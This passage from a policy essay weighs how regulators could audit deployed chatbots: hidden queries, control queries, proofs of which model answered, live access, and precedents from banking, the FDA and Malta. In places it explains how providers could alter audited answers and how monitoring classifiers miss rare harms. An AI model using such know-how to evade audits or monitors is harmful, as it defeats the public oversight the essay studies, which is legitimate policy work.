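| Risk of reoffending, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The detection rates are calculated from the formula above, with $q=0.8$ and 50 control queries, not measured from real attempts at deception. The protocol roughly doubles the detection rate at the lower end, but the rate is still small. In the hate speech data, the gap was under one percentage point and the smaller group made up only 8% of the candidate set, so only a few answers had to be altered.

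### From yes-or-no decisions to chatbots

Godinot and colleagues demonstrated the protocol on yes-or-no classifiers. They expect it to work for other measures if one can calculate how much a single altered answer could change the result. The rate of harmful answers meets this condition. To reduce that rate by one percentage point across 100,000 candidate prompts, a provider would have to alter 1,000 answers, however few answers the regulator retrieved.

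The control queries are harder to adapt to chatbots. A classifier normally gives the same decision each time, so one unexpected answer is informative. A chatbot may word its answer differently every time, so the regulator would have to compare scores or whole distributions of answers. It would need many more controls, and the scorer's errors would add to the innocent mismatches. The published retrieval times are only a rough guide, because the protocol packed many one-bit answers together and a chatbot's answers can run to several pages.

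Fixing the candidate questions in advance also rules out follow-up questions, so an auditing agent couldn't respond to a suspicious answer by trying a different employer or language. Most importantly, the provider prepares the answers, possibly on a system with a different prompt or filter from the one users reach. The commitment prevents the provider from changing those answers later but doesn't prove that the deployed system produced them. The regulator would still need to compare a sample of them with answers from the public service.

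### Proof of which model answered

Cryptography can supply some of the missing evidence. A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model's weights. Alternatively, the provider can use hardware that signs a record of what it is running. Both methods need the provider's cooperation, and the second also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer.

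Godinot and colleagues say that cryptographic proofs may require significant computation, but they don't estimate how much. They are more specific about encrypted inference, a related method in which the model answers a question that the provider can't read. This would remove the need for a list of candidate questions. But a neural network needs at least one encrypted matrix multiplication for each of its layers, whereas retrieving a stored yes-or-no answer needs only one. By that count, an 80-layer chatbot writing 500 tokens would need at least 40,000. The method also often requires changes to the model, so it isn't yet practical for auditing a large chatbot.

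Even if a proof were practical to produce, it could establish only that the approved weights produced a given answer, not that the weights are safe or free of conditional behaviours. The provider could also change the system prompt, filters or tools without invalidating the proof, unless it covered them too. A proof attached only to the regulator's answers would not show what users receive. For that, the provider would have to produce proofs for users' answers too, or at least for a sample that it couldn't choose, and the work required would grow with the number of answers covered.

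## The case for and against continuous access

Hidden questions, control queries and ordinary accounts are all ways of inferring what users receive without seeing it. Continuous access, meaning live access that a regulator keeps even when it has no investigation open, would let it look directly. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Providers change deployed systems without notice.
2. Some of these changes harm users or the public.
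3. Periodic queries miss many of the harmful changes.
4. Live access would reveal them.
5. The costs of live access are bearable.

If these premises are all true, regulators should have continuous access. The evidence for the first three is fairly strong. Outside monitoring has found dozens of apparent changes at commercial endpoints, Grok's outbursts reached the public within hours, and tests of the developers' interface would have missed the faults in Claude Code in 2026. The least supported part is the claim that queries miss "many" harmful changes, since nobody has counted them. The main dispute is over what live access would reveal and what its drawbacks would be. Both depend on what the regulator receives, which could range from a list of software versions to people's private conversations.

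### What live access could consist of

| Form | What it could catch that queries miss | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Change notices | The date and cause of a planned change, including one to a filter or tool that the test questions never touch | Accidental faults and unauthorised edits |
| Version records | Brief changes, and changes on only some servers | Whether a change made the answers worse |
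| Alerts | Harm under conditions that no tester thought of | Harm that the monitor can't recognise |
| Samples of real conversations | What users actually receive | Very rare events |
| Aggregate usage statistics | Users moving into subjects where the system performs badly | Individual bad answers |
| Staff on site | Engineers' suspicions and the reasons for decisions | Most of the traffic, which is far too large to read |

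A version record lists the weights, system prompt, filters and routing rules in use on each server at each moment. It is most useful if software writes it automatically. When someone bypassed xAI's review process in May 2025, nobody would have notified the regulator, but an automatic record would have shown the new prompt at once. A record of routing could also have revealed Anthropic's misrouted requests if somebody had checked it, and neither record would have needed to include anything users wrote.

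Stein and Dunlop want regulators to have usage statistics showing which companies build on which models, in which sectors and for what purposes. A regulator that saw employers starting to use a chatbot to screen job applicants could demand higher reliability from it, even if the chatbot itself hadn't changed. They point to a precedent in Britain, where card companies continuously send anonymised payment data to the Office for National Statistics. But the Office uses the data to study the economy, not to supervise the card companies, and payments are much easier to anonymise than conversations about personal matters such as a divorce.

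### How much live data would reveal

Access to all the traffic doesn't help unless someone can find the harmful conversations in it. Let $b$ be the share of conversations that are harmful, $s$ the share of those that an automated classifier finds, and $f$ the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{share of flags that are real}=\frac{sb}{sb+f(1-b)}$$

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and 10 of them are harmful. A classifier that finds 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest would flag about 10,000 conversations, of which 9 would be harmful. Reviewers would read about 1,100 harmless conversations for every harmful one they found. At two minutes each, reviewing the day's flags would take 42 people eight hours.

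The same classifier works very well when the harm is common:

| Harmful conversations in 10 million | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 10,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |

A fault that affects one conversation in a hundred would therefore be obvious within a day. GPT-4o's sycophancy was probably common enough that OpenAI would have detected it this way if it had had a sycophancy classifier.

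Counting the flags without reading them doesn't solve the problem of rare harm. If the number of harmful conversations doubled from 10 to 20, the classifier would return nine more flags, but the number of false flags typically varies by about 100 from day to day by chance. Even if the regulator knew the normal average exactly, harmful conversations would have to rise from 10 to about 230 before the increase in flags reached two standard deviations. A random sample doesn't solve the problem either, because a regulator that took 1% of the day's conversations would have less than a 10% chance of receiving even one of the 10 harmful ones.

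A second check on the flagged conversations greatly reduces the number of false flags. If another classifier had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 18 flags would remain, 8 of them true cases. But both classifiers might make mistakes on the same material, such as a novelist's murder scene. If the second wrongly confirmed a tenth of the false flags, about 1,000 flags would remain, including the 8 true cases. A small team could read those. The base-rate problem is therefore a strong argument against sending raw flags to a regulator, but a weaker one against monitoring in several stages.

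Providers offer certain business customers terms under which they don't store the content of conversations, so nobody can examine those conversations later. Software can still check each one as it passes and keep only an alert or a count. But nobody can check afterwards whether the alert was right, or run a better classifier over last month's traffic. This is a serious limitation because providers often understand a fault only weeks after it began.

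Live access to a developer's systems also doesn't show a regulator what happens to copies of an open-weight model run on people's own computers. This is a large gap for detecting misuse, but it matters less for detecting unannounced changes, since a developer can't alter a copy that somebody has already downloaded. Companies that host open-weight models for others can change them, and did so repeatedly in the endpoints that researchers monitored. A regulator would therefore need a feed from each host as well as from the developer.

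Live access would therefore reveal changes that queries miss if those changes are widespread or appear in the version records. It is doubtful that it would reveal rare harms, and it would not reveal changes in systems that no provider can see.

### Privacy and usage analysis

The most serious harm is to users, who tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and political opinions. In the example above, the regulator's reviewers would read about 10,000 innocent conversations a day. Stein and Dunlop argue for more monitoring after release, but they warn that government scanning of people's chats with AI limits political freedom, especially where politics is becoming more authoritarian. They compare the extreme form of this scanning to the much-criticised proposals to scan WhatsApp messages on users' devices.

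Data protection law restricts such access too. In the European Union, an authority needs a legal basis and a specific purpose for processing personal data, and may take no more than that purpose requires. Stricter conditions apply to data about health, religion and political opinions. A regulator that wanted every conversation in case some proved useful would struggle to meet these requirements. Deleting names isn't enough to anonymise the conversations, because someone who mentions a job, a small town and a rare disease may be easy to identify.

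Developers have a partial answer, which is to analyse conversations by machine and show people only the totals. Anthropic described its own system for this, called Clio, in 2024. It works roughly like this:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar summaries together.
3. A language model writes a title and description for each group.
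4. The system drops groups with too few users or conversations, and checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

Analysts can see from usage totals what people use an AI service for, and how much, without opening individual chats. If a provider gave a regulator these totals every week, the regulator could see that use for medical advice was growing and shift its own tests toward medical questions.

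However, the minimum group size that protects individuals also hides rare events. If the system dropped every group with fewer than 1,000 conversations, it would drop a group of 10 harmful ones. The totals also mainly describe what users ask for, so they might not show a change in the quality of the answers. Usage analysis is therefore a poor substitute for reading chats to find out whether a few users came to harm, though it is a good one for learning how people use a system.

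The regulator would also have to trust the provider's summaries. Stein and Dunlop mention software that lets outsiders analyse data on a server without seeing it. With such a tool, a regulator could run its own classifier on the provider's computers and take away only the counts. The base-rate problem would remain, since somebody has to read the flagged conversations to know which were flagged correctly, but the provider's staff could do this while the regulator checks a few of their decisions.

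Monitoring fewer people would also reduce the intrusion. Stein and Dunlop report arguments for confining usage monitoring to businesses that deploy autonomous AI agents or work in high-risk industries. They suggest that more information could be shared about industrial uses that don't directly affect people, while consumer services should have less monitoring and more field testing. This seems sensible, though it leaves out the personal conversations in which flattery or bad medical advice does the most damage.

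### Secrets, security and responsibility

Companies would worry about a permanent connection even if it carried no personal data. A version record could reveal an unreleased product, and a competitor could learn from usage statistics which customers to approach. Brundage and colleagues propose showing the most sensitive material only to part of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. A summary would protect secrets but might omit an important detail, so it suits background documents better than evidence of a fault.

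Every additional party with access gives attackers another way in. A regulator's archive of alerts would be an attractive target because it would collect the most dangerous conversations from several companies in one place. The risk depends largely on the kind of access. A one-way feed of version numbers would expose little if stolen, and it gives the regulator no access to the provider's servers. Stolen conversations would expose far more, which is a good reason to keep them at the provider and let officials inspect particular ones there.

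Continuous access would also require staff and computing power. The 42 reviewers in the example, for one service, would equal more than half of the 72 people the EU's AI Office had for regulation and safety in July 2026. In *AuditMAI*, Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024) set out a plan for continuous auditing but accept that recording everything is seldom feasible and, partly for privacy reasons, not sensible. They propose that auditors first decide which questions they need to answer and then log only the relevant evidence.

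This approach came from two industrial projects. In one, software extracts information from environmental permits for a federal agency, and its operators wanted to track the system's average confidence for each kind of information over time. In the other, a health data platform, auditors needed to know whether the system had checked patients' consent. Both questions can be answered automatically from small records. The approach uses few resources because it is selective, but for the same reason it will miss a problem that nobody asked about.

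Continuous access could also make it less clear who is to blame when a system causes harm. Suppose an alert reaches the regulator on Monday and a user is harmed on Thursday. The provider could say that the regulator had seen the same warning and raised no objection. The regulator might hesitate to condemn a system it had been watching for months, and the provider might become less careful because someone else was watching. A law could state that receiving data is not approval and that the provider remains liable. This would resolve most of the legal difficulty, but it wouldn't protect the regulator from public anger, and officials who fear that anger may prefer not to monitor the system.

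### What bank supervisors leave to banks

Bank supervisors have faced a version of this problem for years, because some bank models adjust themselves. A trading algorithm may recalculate its parameters as new prices arrive, so the model a bank uses in June can differ noticeably from the one it tested in January.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, drafted a separate rule for such models. *BoE model risk rule may drive real-time monitoring of AI*, an article on Risk.net, quotes experts who thought that having to rerun performance tests could push banks towards much more intensive monitoring. Some of the firms consulted objected that automatic retesting would need too much computation and might not be practical for trading and pricing models. In *PS6/23* (2023), the PRA merged the rule into its general one on model changes,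 but it still expects firms to make sure that a series of small recalibrations doesn't add up to a large untested change.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's final policy, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), took effect in May 2024 for firms with permission to use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold. These firms should themselves test material changes to a model, including those that build up over time, by comparing its output before and after the change with actual outcomes. Each firm also assesses its own compliance at least once a year and reports to its board. It doesn't routinely send the assessment to the PRA, but it must be able to produce it on request.

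American supervisors leave even more to the banks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April, describes ongoing monitoring as good practice but lets each bank decide how often to do it. The agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information about these systems, so American bank supervision doesn't yet have a tested rule for chatbots.

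The banking precedent favours firms doing their own monitoring, but it applies imperfectly to chatbots. A bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted and can check its model's predictions against the results. A chatbot provider rarely learns whether a user followed the chatbot's medical advice, let alone what happened next. Banks also lose money when their models fail, whereas much of the harm from a chatbot falls on people other than the provider.

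### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a different approach, reviewing some changes to medical device software before they are made. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some changes still require a new application. Medmarc's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs)* reported in September 2026 that an international forum of device regulators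 had posted its own guidance on such plans.

A chatbot's provider could file a similar plan for its system prompt. The plan might allow changes of tone at any time if the new version passes agreed tests for sycophancy and dangerous advice, but require a new review before the provider removes a safety instruction. The regulator would do most of its work once instead of daily. An employee's unapproved edit to Grok would also have clearly breached such a plan. But a plan covers only intended changes, and its usefulness is limited by the quality of the tests it specifies.

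Even the FDA, which has the best-developed system for agreeing changes in advance, doesn't treat testing before deployment as sufficient. Its *Request for Public Comment* acknowledges that static benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing clinical conditions. Users' habits, how a hospital uses the device in its work, and new clinical guidelines can all affect the results. The request, which Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) dates to September 30, 2025, asked for practical ways to detect, assess and reduce such changes in performance once devices are in use.

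| Regulator | What it sees continuously under these rules | What it sees at other times | What it leaves to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRA | Nothing | Self-assessments, on request | Testing changes and monitoring performance |
| US bank agencies | Nothing | Evidence gathered through ordinary supervision | The method and frequency of monitoring |
| FDA | Nothing | The change plan, and new submissions for changes that need them | Making and testing the planned changes |

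All three have other sources of information, but none of these rules gives the regulator a live view of the model. Two heavily regulated industries therefore work with a mixture of firms' own monitoring, records and regulators' power to demand them, though this doesn't show that live access would fail.

### Who favours which design

Malta has tried recording AI systems continuously without having officials watch them continuously. Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues (2021), several of whom ran the country's technology regulator, describe its certification scheme in *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A certified AI system must have a "forensic node", which stores its inputs and outputs in real time, much like an aircraft's flight recorder. Normally a separate "harness" checks that the outputs stay within declared limits. The operator also appoints a technical administrator,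 who must be able to stop the system or restore an earlier version if an authority requires it. Independent auditors re-examine the system after every material change, and at least every two years.

Ellul and colleagues want the scheme to be voluntary unless a sector's authority requires it, as Malta's health authority did for a COVID-19 contact-tracing app. They argue that the risk comes from the activity, not from the use of AI. Full recording is easy to justify for a system that approves loans, because people expect lenders to keep files. Full recording of a general chatbot would create the store of private conversations that critics of monitoring fear.

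Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, put more weight on examining an algorithm after training and before release, because real-world results depend partly on luck. If a regulator judges a lender only by how many borrowers default, it may punish the lender for a recession. Examining the algorithm itself is fairer and can prevent harm, but it can also cost more. The argument is a good reason not to treat every rise in harmful conversations as the provider's fault. It fits a loan model better than a chatbot, because in their framework the firm chooses its algorithm once and then deploys it, while a chatbot's provider may choose again every week.

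The other proposals differ mainly in who would do the monitoring. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, while Stein and Dunlop want governments to require reporting after release, because AI companies had declined to commit to voluntarily sharing such information with public bodies. Hungary's government wants experts inside the laboratories, and Anthropic has accepted embedded evaluators of its own choosing.

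Gillis and colleagues also point out that a regulator can set a rule about the algorithm in advance but check compliance only after something goes wrong, which avoids many expensive audits. Combined with automatic records, this offers a reasonable compromise for chatbots. The regulator would continuously receive version records, change notices and usage totals. The provider would keep the alerts and any conversations it lawfully stores, and officials could inspect the relevant ones when a complaint, an alert or an unexplained change gave them a reason. This would intrude far less on privacy and take far less staff time than a feed of conversations, and the provider would remain responsible for its own monitoring. The main weakness is that if a rare harm occurred without a change in version number and the provider's monitoring missed it, it would be discovered only when somebody complained.
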